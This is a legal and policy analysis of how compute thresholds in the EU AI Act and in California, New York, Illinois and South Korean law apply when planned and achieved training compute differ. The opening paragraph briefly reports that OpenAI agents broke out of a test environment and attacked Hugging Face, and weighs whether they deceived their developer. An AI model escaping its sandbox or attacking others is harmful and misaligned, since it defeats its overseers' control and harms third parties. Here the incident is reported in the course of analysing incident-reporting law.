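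The last kind of incident excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, there were no reports of injuries or damage near $1 billion. So only the clause on deception could plausibly apply, and that would depend on whether the agents deceived OpenAI and on what the test was designed to elicit. According to the committee's analysis, the legislature had narrowed some of the categories to incidents that actually result in harm.

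Whistleblower protection probably applies earliest in training. A frontier developer may not retaliate against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. This part of SB 53 is in the Labor Code, which defines catastrophic risk in terms of a "foundation model" and sets no compute threshold in that definition. These employees could therefore be protected when they report a danger from a model at 4 × 10^25 operations, even if it is not yet a frontier model, because their employer is already a frontier developer.

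### What counts as deploying a model

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party. The definition doesn't mention a public launch or payment, so a single customer appears to be enough. If a developer gives a bank early access to a model for daily fraud checks, the developer has to publish the transparency report by the time access begins, even if the general launch is three months away.

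Access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model doesn't count as deployment, but early-access programmes often mix purposes. A bank, for example, may use the model for real work and also send the developer comments on the model's errors, and the act has no test for which purpose is primary. The committee's summary of the bill omitted this exception. Without it, a developer would have had to publish a report before letting a testing organisation use its model.

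Internal use, however extensive, never counts as deployment because no third party is involved. It is less clear whether an affiliate, such as a parent or sister company, is a third party. The act adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's but doesn't mention affiliates in its definition of "deploy". If a laboratory's parent company put the model in a public product, its users would be third parties, but if the parent's engineers only used the model to write code, the laboratory could argue that it was still in internal use.

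A federal agency is probably a third party, so supplying a model only to a government customer would count as deployment. But SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between the developer and a federal body, and a secrecy clause in such a contract could keep the developer from publishing the report.

Every frontier developer's transparency report must include:

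- the developer's website and a way to contact it;
- the model's release date, languages and types of output;
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

A large developer's report must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. The report doesn't have to include how much compute the developer planned or used. The developer can publish the report at the same time as it releases the model, so the law doesn't guarantee the public or the state any time to read it before people start using the model.

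### Updates, and compute added later

A developer must also publish a report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, a term the act doesn't define. A large developer's framework has to explain how the company decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report, so each large developer writes its own test and must then follow it. A smaller frontier developer has to interpret the term without a required framework.

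This test does not directly depend on how much compute an update used. Fine-tuning using 1% of the original compute could greatly change a model's dangerous abilities, while a much longer run might only improve its translations. A company could reasonably base its test on capabilities, compute or both.

Compute determines whether a model is a frontier model. Under SB 53, the total includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can become a frontier model after its release.

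Suppose a company with $800 million in revenue releases its largest model, trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, in February. The model is below the threshold, so the company owes no transparency report. In June it starts a round of reinforcement learning that will add 1.5 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26. On the natural reading, it becomes a frontier developer on the day that round begins, and a large one because of its revenue, so it needs a published framework at once. If it releases the updated model in August, it must publish the transparency report by then.

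The better reading is that the model is a new frontier model in August, because it was not a frontier model before. The company might object that the model is not "new", because customers have used it since February, and that there was no existing frontier model to modify. A court would probably reject that reading, because it would let a developer avoid the report by crossing the threshold after release.

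The same rule applies to frequent small updates. If a developer started at 9 × 10^25 operations and added 3 × 10^24 every week, the total would reach 1.02 × 10^26 with the fourth update, and the report would be due when customers received that version.

It is less clear who is responsible when one company trains a model and another modifies it. If a startup downloads a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of its own, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. The law defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that only the startup's own 2 × 10^25 counts and that it is not covered. The original developer never exceeded the threshold either, so on this reading nobody owes a report for the modified model, even though it is a frontier model.

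### New York's and Illinois's wording

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes the amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 as the final version. Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, followed on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

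| Wording | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company is covered if it | Trained or started training a model for which it has used, or "intends to use", enough compute | The same | Trains or starts training a model "using computing power that meets" the threshold |
| Deployment excludes access mainly for | Developing or evaluating | Developing or evaluating | Researching, developing or evaluating |
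| A different schedule for internal-use summaries | The developer specifies it | The developer requests it and the state office agrees | The developer specifies it; updates are as the state agency agrees |
| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe it |

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses California's definition of a frontier developer almost word for word, and the codified version in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* has the same language.

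New York's earlier wording defined "deploy" as "to use a frontier model" or to make it available to others, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research site. As in SB 1047, the exceptions were for training, evaluation and legal compliance. A company whose engineers used a new model for ordinary programming would therefore have deployed it. The amendment removed internal use from the definition and adopted California's periodic summaries instead.

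An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill also dealt explicitly with planned training. It defined a large developer as one that had already trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for such models. A separate clause applied to anyone who "sets out to train" a model that would make them a large developer "if completed as planned". Before training, they would have had to adopt a safety protocol and send the state a copy, but the protocol could leave out the testing procedures required of established developers. This avoided much of the catch-22 complaint against SB 1047, since nobody would have had to specify tests for a model they had not yet trained. The amended act has no such clause, and a company's first framework is due on the same terms as in California.

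The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely tracks the definitions in the other two states, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes, but it omits the words "intends to use". It defines a frontier developer as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of," a frontier model using enough computing power to meet the threshold.

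A court would probably count planned compute under the Illinois definition. Read literally, the definition may not cover a company until its total training compute passes 10^26 operations, but then the word "initiates" would have no effect, because a company that has just started training cannot have used that much. A developer contesting coverage could still point out that Illinois legislators had California's wording on planned compute available and left it out.

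Illinois also has a filing requirement that applies before deployment. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but doesn't have to describe any model or give its compute or start date. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The New York State Senate's listing of New York's amended act also includes a section on disclosure by large developers.

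The duty to publish a framework begins a year later in Illinois, on 1 January 2028. Annual independent audits become mandatory the same day. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* identifies this audit requirement as the first in the United States. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after 1 January 2028 has 90 days before the audit duty applies. California and New York give new large developers no similar period before the framework duty applies.

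### South Korea's wording

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, counts only achieved compute. Article 32 places safety duties on operators of AI systems whose cumulative compute "used" for training has reached 10^26 operations, a level set by decree. The decree also sets conditions on how advanced the system is and how serious its effects could be. Unlike California's law, Article 32 has no clause about compute a developer intends to use.

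A developer planning a run of 5 × 10^26 operations would therefore be covered in California from the first day of training but, on the wording of the Korean act, only after about a fifth of the run. The Korean duties include identifying, assessing and reducing risks over the system's whole life cycle, which creates the same difficulty as the EU's life-cycle duty because part of that life cycle is over before the law applies.

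### Compliance in 2026

When SB 53 took effect, the large companies it covers already had most of the required documents, and the legislature noted in its findings that the major developers had adopted frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic published a framework written for the California law in December 2025. The law also lets a developer put its transparency report in a system card, a document many companies already publish with a new model, so a reader may not notice which parts the law requires.

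So far, "only a handful" of models have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

In the best-known dispute, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model combined high cybersecurity capability with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it did not think this model could work that way. The two sides disagreed about what OpenAI had promised to do before release, but neither seems to have questioned whether SB 53 covered the model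 or whether OpenAI had deployed it.

The Attorney General does not appear to have announced a penalty in that case or any other under SB 53. Only large frontier developers can face the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The legislature reduced that maximum from $10 million. A smaller company that deployed a frontier model without a transparency report would break the law but would not face this penalty. An employee who suffered retaliation could still sue.

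There also seems to have been no public dispute over whether a model crossed the compute threshold. Outsiders would find it hard to start one, because a company that believes its model is just below 10^26 publishes nothing under SB 53, and a company that believes its model is above that doesn't have to disclose the amount of compute. Critics would have to rely on outside estimates, which are often too rough to settle a close case.

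More information should be available from 1 January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing yearly reports of anonymised, combined data on the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must begin similar reports on whistleblower disclosures on the same date. Neither report has to include the number of frontier developers.

A Trump executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the California and New York laws could be prime targets. SB 53 provides that it doesn't apply to the extent that federal law preempts it.

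## What happens when planned and achieved compute differ?

The EU AI Act, SB 1047 and SB 53 all base some duties on planned compute, but a developer may stop a run early, do more post-training than it expected, or decide not to release the model.

The table applies the three texts to five such cases. T is each law's threshold, which is 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 operations under SB 53. SB 1047 also had a cost condition, so its T is the amount of compute at which a run meets both conditions, about 1.43 × 10^26 operations at the price Heim and Koessler estimated. The developer has more than $500 million in revenue and, except in the third case, intends to sell the model in the EU. The SB 1047 column shows what would have applied if the governor had signed the bill.

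| Case | EU AI Act, on the Commission's reading | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run planned at 1.2T stops at 0.4T | Notice within two weeks of the estimate; Article 55 duties never start. No procedure for withdrawing the notice | Security, shutdown capability and published protocol before training. No answer on when these duties end | Framework from the first day of training; no transparency report. No answer on when coverage ends |
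| Pre-training ends at 0.8T and post-training adds 0.3T | Notice within two weeks of knowing that the total will pass T; Article 55 duties from T | No clear answer on whether post-training counts. If it does, the first duties were due before pre-training | Framework once the company intends to pass T; transparency report at deployment |
| A company uses a 2T model only internally | Nothing, unless the use is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights. No answer on the notice deadline if the use changes later | All duties before training, then an assessment and safeguards before ordinary internal use | Framework and regular summaries of risk assessments; no transparency report |
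| Continuous updates take a model past T | Notice within two weeks of knowing. No answer on how far ahead the developer must look | Duties before training and before release are overdue when the total passes T. No procedure for catching up | Framework once the company intends to pass T; report with the first version above T. No answer on how far ahead "intends" reaches |
| An outside company adds compute | The outside company is a provider if it adds more than a third of the original compute. No clear answer if a smaller addition takes the total past T | The outside company is a developer if it fine-tunes a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million | Apparently no report for the modified version, unless the outside company's own compute passes T |

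### A run planned at 1.2T stops at 0.4T

Suppose a developer stops training after a third of the planned compute because the model is learning more slowly than hoped. In the EU, the developer should already have notified the European Commission, because its estimate before the run was above T. The Article 55 duties never begin, since the Commission applies them only from the moment a model meets the condition.

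If the developer releases the smaller model anyway, it still has the ordinary duties of a general-purpose AI provider, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy. As a rough test, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model at 0.4T has used 40 times that much compute.

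SB 1047 would have cost this developer the most. Its first duties applied "before beginning to initially train a covered model", so the developer would have paid for the security measures, the shutdown capability and the protocol before finding out that the run would fail. The bill included no way to declare a run abandoned. The developer would have had to keep the full protocol for as long as it made the covered model available plus five years, a period that is hard to apply to a model that was never released.

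The outcome could also have protected a developer that skipped the protocol. If training then stopped at 0.4T, the developer could have argued that it never began to train a covered model, because no model "trained using" more than T ever existed.

Under SB 53, the company became a frontier developer on the first day of training because it intended to use more than T. After cancelling, it has not used that much compute and no longer intends to, so the definition seems to no longer cover it. The state could reply that the company "initiated" the training with that intention, and that changing its mind later doesn't undo this. The first reading fits the legislative history better, because an analysis for the California Assembly lists "excluding foundation models that do not meet the compute threshold" among the changes that narrowed the bill. The question matters only for a company whose first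 qualifying run fails, since an earlier model trained above T would keep the company covered.

### Can a provider withdraw a notice?

Article 52 has no procedure for withdrawing a notice. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the article's six paragraphs deal with the notice, the provider's arguments, their rejection, designation by the Commission, reassessment and the public list. The guidelines explain what to do when an estimate rises above T, but not when one falls below it.

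The gap usually does little harm, because a notice doesn't trigger the Article 55 duties. The provider can tell the AI Office that it has stopped the run. A model that never reached T should not appear on the public list, because the list covers models with systemic risk.

The case is more awkward if the provider sent arguments with its notice and the run stops below T before the Commission has decided on them. Under Article 52(3), a model whose provider fails to persuade the Commission "shall be considered to be" a systemic-risk model. If the Commission rejected the arguments, the model could be labelled a systemic risk while its provider had no new duties, because the Article 55 duties still would not begin below T. The provider could object that the procedure is for models that meet the condition, which this one never did.

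A provider that has successfully contested the classification must notify the Commission again if any of the facts behind the decision change substantially. Cutting the compute by two-thirds would presumably count, although it only makes the model less likely to be dangerous. That provider may therefore have to report the cancellation, while one that accepted the classification doesn't.

The developer might also keep its saved copy of the 0.4T model and train it further a year later. The European Commission considers this the same model. If the new plan again ends at 1.2T, the old notice already contains the right number, and the guidelines don't address whether that notice is still valid. A cautious provider would notify again, since a notice requires only an estimate and a description of the method, and failing to notify can lead to a fine.

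### Post-training takes a model from 0.8T to 1.1T

In the EU, a developer that planned both phases together should have notified before pre-training, because its first estimate was 1.1T. If it chose the extra reinforcement learning only after seeing the pre-trained model, the two-week notification period starts when it makes that decision.

The Article 55 duties begin when total compute reaches T, two-thirds of the way through post-training, when about 91% of the final compute has been used. If post-training takes six weeks and the developer decides on it the day before it starts, the notice is due after about two weeks and the duties start after four weeks. The developer therefore has about a month to prepare its risk assessment, and the Commission may have only two weeks' warning.

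SB 1047 handled this case badly. A covered model was either one "trained using" enough compute or one "created by fine-tuning a covered model". A model at 0.8T is not a covered model, so the post-trained model doesn't meet the second description. It might meet the first, but the California Legislature never specified whether "trained" includes later training by the same developer.

Suppose a developer planned to train a model with no more compute than the threshold, T, but ended up using 1.1T. If the bill covered that model, the developer should have had its protocol in place before pre-training, when it had no plan to exceed T. If not, the bill would have left out a model that exceeded its threshold.

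The California Legislature avoided this problem in SB 53 by counting compute used for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" toward the total. Once the company approves the extra compute, it immediately needs a published framework, which is hard for a company that expected to stay below T and doesn't already have one.

### A 2T model that stays inside the company

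The EU rules cover some internal use, because the European Commission counts a model as placed on the market if the company's internal use of it is "essential for providing a product or service" to others or affects people's rights in the Union. A company that screens job applicants in Paris with its own 2T model would therefore have all the duties of a systemic-risk provider, but one that uses the model only for research experiments probably would not.

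Many uses fall between these two. Engineers might use the model to write part of the code for a product that the company sells in Europe, and it is unclear whether that makes the model essential to the product. The company could also challenge the Commission's reading in court because the Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market. A company that uses its own model does not supply it to anyone.

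The deadline is unclear if a company changes how it uses a model. Suppose the company trains the model for research, sends no notice, and starts using it for customer service six months later. The model passed T long before that, so the two weeks "after that requirement is met" ended before the company had placed anything on the market. The most sensible deadline would be two weeks after the company decides on the new use. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives some support for this by describing the duty as covering systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market".

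SB 1047 was much clearer. The duties before training applied whether or not the model was released. The second set was due before any use "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model, apart from legal compliance, so staff using the model for ordinary coding would have triggered it. The developer had to repeat its signed statement of compliance every year only while the model remained in or available for "commercial or public use", and the bill didn't specify whether writing a company's own software counts as commercial.

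The company never deploys the model, so it never owes a transparency report under SB 53. Its framework, summaries for the state and incident reports still cover internal use, and the incident form must include whether an incident "was associated with internal use".

### Continuous training with no distinct run

Suppose a company has trained a model with 0.9T of compute, where T is the legal threshold, and adds 0.01T every week. The total will reach T in ten weeks, but the company never decides on a run that crosses the threshold.

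In the EU, the developer must monitor its "actual and expected compute usage", so it can't wait until the total reaches T. It is hard to decide when the developer knew that the model would cross T. If it has committed to another ten weeks of updates, it arguably knows now. If it renews the programme month by month, it could claim not to know until the last renewal.

Erben and colleagues propose that notice be due once the developer commits to passing the threshold within a defined period, but they leave the length of that period open. In this example, notice would be due at 0.96T with a four-week period, 0.74T with a six-month period, and 0.48T with a one-year period.

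Measurement error also matters more when compute grows slowly. In a large run, an error as big as the Commission's 30% margin might shift the date of crossing by a few weeks. If compute grows by 0.01T a week, the same error could put the actual crossing 23 weeks before the developer's count reaches T, or 43 weeks after. A developer that meets the accuracy standard could therefore notify almost half a year late.

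The Commission's broad definition of a model adds to the problem because the compute total never resets while the provider keeps developing the model. A model that gets modest updates for years can pass T without ever being among the most advanced, and its provider would then have to argue that the presumption is wrong. If the Commission agrees, the provider must notify again after a "substantial change" in the facts, but if the model is updated weekly, no single change might look substantial.

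SB 1047's deadlines did not fit this case. Its first duties were due before initial training, which ended long ago in this example. The next were due before release, but customers are already using the model when its total passes T. A careful developer could have completed both sets early based on a forecast, but one that did not expect to pass T would have been in breach at once, with no grace period. The cost condition used cloud prices "at the start of training", which could be years in the past, so the model might have passed $100 million at out-of-date prices.

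SB 53 works better at release, because the report is due with the first version above T. The duty to have a framework begins earlier, once the company "intends to use" more than T, and the definition has no time limit. So a company that intends to keep updating its model indefinitely arguably intends to pass T eventually. A court would probably look for a more definite plan, such as an approved budget.

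### An outside company adds compute

Companies often take a model that another company has trained and train it further. In the EU, the company doing the further training becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative criterion for such a change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

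If the original model used 1.5T, an outside company that adds 0.4T (27%) has no provider obligations. If it adds 0.6T (40%), it becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model and must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55, because the Commission presumes that a modified systemic-risk model also has high-impact capabilities. The Commission justifies this by arguing that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the new risks from such a large modification. The outside company only has to document its own changes and data.

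If the outside company doesn't know how much compute the original model used and can't estimate it, its limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. If the original model used 10^26 FLOP, a company that knew this could add up to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP before becoming a provider, but one that didn't know and couldn't estimate it could add only 3.3 × 10^24. Developers that keep their compute secret therefore lower the limit for companies that build on their largest models and can't estimate the figure.

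The rule works less well for original models between 0.75T and T, because an outside company can bring the total above T without becoming a provider. For example, if the original used 0.9T and an outside company adds 0.25T, the total is 1.15T, but the addition is only 28% of the original, so the outside company isn't a provider. The original provider didn't make the change and owes no notice for it. The Commission could still decide that the model had changed significantly, because the one-third figure is only indicative.

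If the original used 0.8T and the addition is 0.3T, the outside company becomes a provider, because it has added 37.5% to the original's compute. The Commission's rules for modified systemic-risk models don't apply, since the original was not a systemic-risk model. But Article 51 counts the cumulative compute used to train a model, regardless of who used it, so the outside company should probably notify. Erben and colleagues recommend the same.

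A modified model can also be modified again. If company B adds 30% to the compute used for company A's model, and company C then adds 30% to the total for B's version, C has added 39% of A's compute. The guidelines don't specify whether "original model" means A's model, which would make C a provider, or B's version, which would not.

When customers fine-tune a model through the developer's service, the Commission may treat either company as the one modifying the model. It considers control over the model's weights an important factor. If the developer is the one modifying it, the one-third criterion doesn't apply, and the extra training is part of the developer's lifecycle for the model.

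SB 1047 set a fixed limit for outside companies that fine-tuned a covered model. Using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model, and the company would have had a developer's duties before starting. Below that limit, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that modified copies did not pose unreasonable risks. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the SB 1047 limit is close to the EU's limit of one-third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^27, the EU would allow about ten times as much fine-tuning compute as SB 1047.

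The final text of the bill seems to contain a drafting error here. It applied the $10 million minimum to smaller modifications as well, so under a literal reading, fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million produced neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. At $70 million for 10^26 operations, this would include any fine-tuning that used less than about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, which is enough to remove many of a model's safeguards. A court might have corrected the error, given the bill's purpose.

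SB 53 has no special rule for outside companies and seems to count only each company's own compute. If an outside company adds 0.3T to a 1.5T model and sells the result, it is selling a frontier model without being a frontier developer. The original developer has published a report on its own version but apparently doesn't have to publish one on the new version.

### Two kinds of error

A law can impose unneeded duties on a model that never reaches the threshold, or impose duties late on a model that crosses it unexpectedly.

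A law that bases duties on planned compute imposes them unnecessarily when a run planned above the threshold T ends below it. A run planned at 1.2T would have to fall about 17% short of its plan, while one planned at 5T would have to fall 80% short. Most of these errors should therefore come from runs planned just above T and runs that developers cancel.

When a run planned to cross the threshold falls short, the wasted effort depends on what the law required beforehand. In the EU, the developer has sent an incorrect estimate. Under SB 53, a large developer has published a framework for a model that didn't need one, which is a small loss if it plans to train another. Under SB 1047, it would have built its security and shutdown systems and written a full protocol. Some of that spending would still have been useful, because a 0.4T model can also be stolen.

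Duties based on achieved compute don't apply to models that never reach the threshold, but they always start after part of the training is done. The Article 55 duties start halfway through a 2T run, even if the developer knew from the first day that the run would reach 2T. Duties based on planned compute start late only if the plan changes, as when unexpected post-training takes a model from 0.8T to 1.1T.

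Duties that start late do more harm if the law gives the developer no time to catch up. The EU allows two weeks for the notice, but no extra time for the Article 55 duties. SB 53 allows no time for the framework, and under SB 1047 a developer whose duties started late could never have met the original deadline. Unneeded duties mostly cost the developer money. Late ones can put a careful company in breach of the law. They also expose the public to some risk, because nobody had to secure the model or assess its dangers during training.

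Duties that apply only at release largely avoid both errors, because the developer can calculate total training compute by then. SB 53's transparency report is not required for a model that stopped at 0.4T, and it is due on time for one that ended at 1.1T. But it is also not required for a 2T model that the company keeps for internal use.

For duties based on planned compute, reducing unneeded compliance increases delayed compliance, and vice versa. Suppose ten developers each have a 60% chance of passing the threshold T. If all ten must notify at once, about four notices will be unneeded. If they may wait until they are certain, about six will notify later than they could have. An unneeded notice takes very little work, so requiring immediate notice seems to add little burden. If the duty were a full safety protocol, the same rule would make about four companies write one for models that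 never reached the threshold.

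## What does each timing tempt developers to do, and what can regulators check?

Some gaps between planned and achieved compute are honest mistakes, but a developer can also create one on purpose or delay finding out about it. The benefit depends on which duty the developer delays or avoids. Delaying an EU notice saves very little work, because the notice needs only an estimate and a method. Delaying SB 53's framework saves more. Staying below the EU threshold altogether saves the most, because the provider then never has to do the risk assessments and security work in Article 55. Heim and Koessler's advice to use compute only as a first filter also helps here, because developers have less reason to avoid a threshold that triggers only light duties.

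The temptation to adjust the numbers is mostly a problem for runs planned between the threshold, T, and perhaps 1.5T. A company planning a 5T run could not credibly forecast 0.9T. If the law applies at release, however, a company can avoid it with a model of any size by keeping the model to itself.

### Low forecasts and late knowledge

When a duty depends on planned compute, a developer gains from a low forecast. Suppose a developer's own tests show its chips working at 30% of their peak speed, which puts a run at 1.2T. If the developer assumes 24% instead, the forecast falls to 0.96T and no notice is due. Outsiders would find this hard to challenge, because 24% is within the published range for large runs. The forecast meets the numerical part of the European Commission's accuracy standard, since 1.2T is within 30% of 0.96T. But it fails the requirement that the estimate be accurate in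 the provider's "best judgement", which in this case was 1.2T.

In the EU, a low forecast mostly gives the provider more time. The provider has to keep monitoring its compute, and a run heading for 1.2T in 100 days will have used 0.24T by day 20, compared with the 0.19T forecast. From about then, the provider would struggle to claim it didn't know the run would cross the threshold. A low forecast would have helped more under SB 1047, where a cost estimate just under $100 million could arguably have kept the model outside the bill permanently.

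A developer can also gain by making decisions late. It might approve 0.9T of pre-training in January and leave the post-training budget until the summer, although everyone involved expects post-training to add 0.3T. The Commission's "reasonably foresee" wording probably covers this case, while Article 52's "known" and SB 53's "intends" give the company more room to argue that they don't. But regulators can't assume that a staged budget is evasion, since a company may reasonably want to see the pre-trained model before deciding how much to spend on post-training.

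Fixed reporting dates add a smaller incentive of the same kind. Under BIS's proposed quarterly schedule, a company that approved a plan on 16 April would have reported it three months later than one that approved it on 14 April.

### When did training begin?

SB 53 begins to cover a company when it starts training, and SB 1047's first duties were due just before training started. Developers therefore benefit from claiming a later start date. Large runs usually follow smaller experimental ones, and the two can overlap. If engineers run the full cluster for two weeks to check that it works, then continue training from the saved weights, the company could call those two weeks a test.

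The Commission's rules for counting compute suggest that training begins with the earliest run whose weights were built into the finished model. Under those rules, a provider can leave out exploratory research that improves the model only through "lessons learnt by humans". But if it builds existing weights into a new model, for example by using them as the starting point, the compute behind those weights counts. On this reading, the two weeks in the example would count.

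Regulators could apply that test only in hindsight, because a developer that trains three candidate models side by side doesn't know at the start which one it will keep. The Commission also wrote these rules to settle how much compute counts, and California has no equivalent rules. Until a court or regulator provides some, the company's own description of its early runs will matter a lot.

### Stopping short and staying inside

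If a duty depends on the running total, the developer has a reason to stop just below T. South Korea's law is the clearest example, because it counts only compute already used. A company there can train to 0.99T with no safety duties under Article 32, see how good the model is, and then decide whether further training is worth the burden of complying.

A company might also hand part of the training to someone else. The European Commission counts later development that others do on the provider's behalf, which covers a contractor. It is less clear whether this wording covers a business partner that trains the model further for its own products and then shares the results.

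The choice of which operations count also creates incentives. Erben and colleagues warn that each definition of cumulative compute gives developers a reason to design systems that technically comply but defeat the purpose of the count. One example is the exclusion of parent models in distillation, which Casper and colleagues criticised. A developer choosing between two methods of similar quality will tend to prefer the one whose compute it can leave out.

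If a law starts to apply at release, developers have a reason not to release. A developer can use a model internally for a long time, or give it to a few early customers and call their access evaluation. It can also train a smaller model on the large model's outputs and release only the smaller one. Commercial pressure discourages all of this, since an unreleased model brings in no customers while competitors keep launching theirs. That pressure is weaker if the company values the model mainly for its own research.

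Rules for updating a threshold can also influence what developers do. Erben and colleagues considered tying the threshold to the largest known training runs, for example by setting it at a tenth of their compute, but worried that leading companies would then choose what to disclose in order to move it. If regulators instead reviewed the threshold on fixed dates, companies could schedule their training around the reviews.

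### Notifying everything

A cautious company might instead notify regulators too often. A notice costs almost nothing and a missing one can lead to a large fine, so a lawyer might well advise a client to notify regulators of every plan that has any chance of reaching T.

Too many notices would be a problem because regulators can examine only a limited number of models. Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds work best when they pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In 2025 they recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26, because 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. If companies also had to notify the Commission of runs planned at 0.7T or 0.8T, it would have even more models to sort through.

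How much harm this does depends on how much work each notice requires of the regulator. If a notice gives only a compute estimate, the European Commission can file it and wait. If the provider contests the classification, the Commission must give reasons for its decision either way, and before rejecting the provider's arguments it must send a draft decision, hear the provider and give it access to the file. Reading fifty notices of the first kind might take a few days, but handling fifty contested ones could occupy a team for months.

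Companies also have reasons not to notify when they don't have to. A notice draws the regulator's attention to a model, and a provider that notifies without contesting the presumption may find it harder to argue later that its model is unremarkable. The follow-up emails in the BIS proposal would have discouraged unnecessary notices too.

### Is avoidance self-defeating?

Heim and Koessler argue that a developer that cuts its compute to stay below the threshold has made the kind of model the law was meant to leave alone. For a given design and training method, a model trained with less compute is less capable and therefore less dangerous. They contrast this with a threshold based on test scores, since a developer might be able to lower its model's score on a particular test without making the model much less capable.

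The argument works best for large cuts. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year. At that rate, a company that cut a planned run from 5T to 0.99T would give up about 14 months of growth, which a company competing to have the best model is unlikely to accept. But cutting from 1.1T to 0.99T gives up only about one month of growth, and customers might never notice the difference. The companies with the most reason to cut compute, those planning runs just above T, would therefore lose little by doing so.

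The argument also assumes that training methods stay the same. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that more efficient methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, but they regard this as ordinary progress rather than circumvention. That seems right about companies' motives, since they would look for efficient methods even without a law. But a regulator may still face a model trained with less than T that has abilities that used to require 3T.

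For a long time, more efficient training did not keep developers below thresholds, because they used the savings to train larger models. Erben and colleagues note that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, even as methods improved. GPT-5 is a partial exception because it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, though OpenAI's reasons seem to have been commercial.

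Post-training weakens the argument in a similar way. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while usually using very little compute themselves. A 0.9T model with improvements at the low end of that range would perform like an unimproved 4.5T model. Competitors have the same techniques, so it would still trail an equally improved 5T model, and a developer that stayed below the threshold would still lose its place among the leaders. This changes little for a threshold meant to find the most advanced models, but one meant to catch every model that could help someone build a weapon may now miss some below T.

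Developers can also shift compute from training to use, for example by having a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a study of ways to govern models in use, points out that the EU and US compute thresholds do not count this compute. He suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in one design might take only 10^24 in another that does more computation per question, though he offers these figures only as an illustration. The developer has to pay for the extra computation every time someone uses the model, which may be acceptable for a few valuable tasks but too expensive for a free chatbot.

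Ansari calls the idea that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier", while Erben and colleagues say only that the correlation has weakened. They consider the compute used to run a model outside the scope of a threshold aimed at developers, and they note that the Commission can designate a capable model that is below T. Ansari still considers training thresholds useful for a first screening, so the practical disagreement is smaller than his wording suggests.

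Heim and Koessler's argument applies only to developers that use less compute. A developer that forecasts low compute use, decides late how much to use, disputes the start date or keeps its model in-house can still train the model as planned. The model is just as capable, but the law applies later or not at all. In these cases, the law has to rely on checks and penalties.

### What can a regulator prove?

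Each trigger depends on a different event, and some events are easier to prove than others.

| Event | Records that could show it | What may stay in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows or intends that a model will pass T | Budgets, chip reservations, results of scaling experiments, internal messages | What people had concluded, and when |
| Training starts | Cluster logs, cloud bills, a jump in electricity use | Whether an early run was an experiment |
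| The total passes T | Training logs, chip hours, energy use | Chip utilisation, and which operations count |
| Release | The product itself, customer contracts | Whether early users were customers or evaluators |

Most evidence of a plan comes from the company that made it. A regulator could check whether the parts of the detailed notice that Erben and colleagues propose are consistent with each other, but it would see only the plan the company chose to submit. They also mention a proposal to have developers predict a model's test results before full training, which would show whether they understand what they are building. Regulators could similarly compare each compute forecast with the final figure. One forecast that is 20% too low proves little, but four in a row, all just under T, would be hard to explain as honest mistakes.

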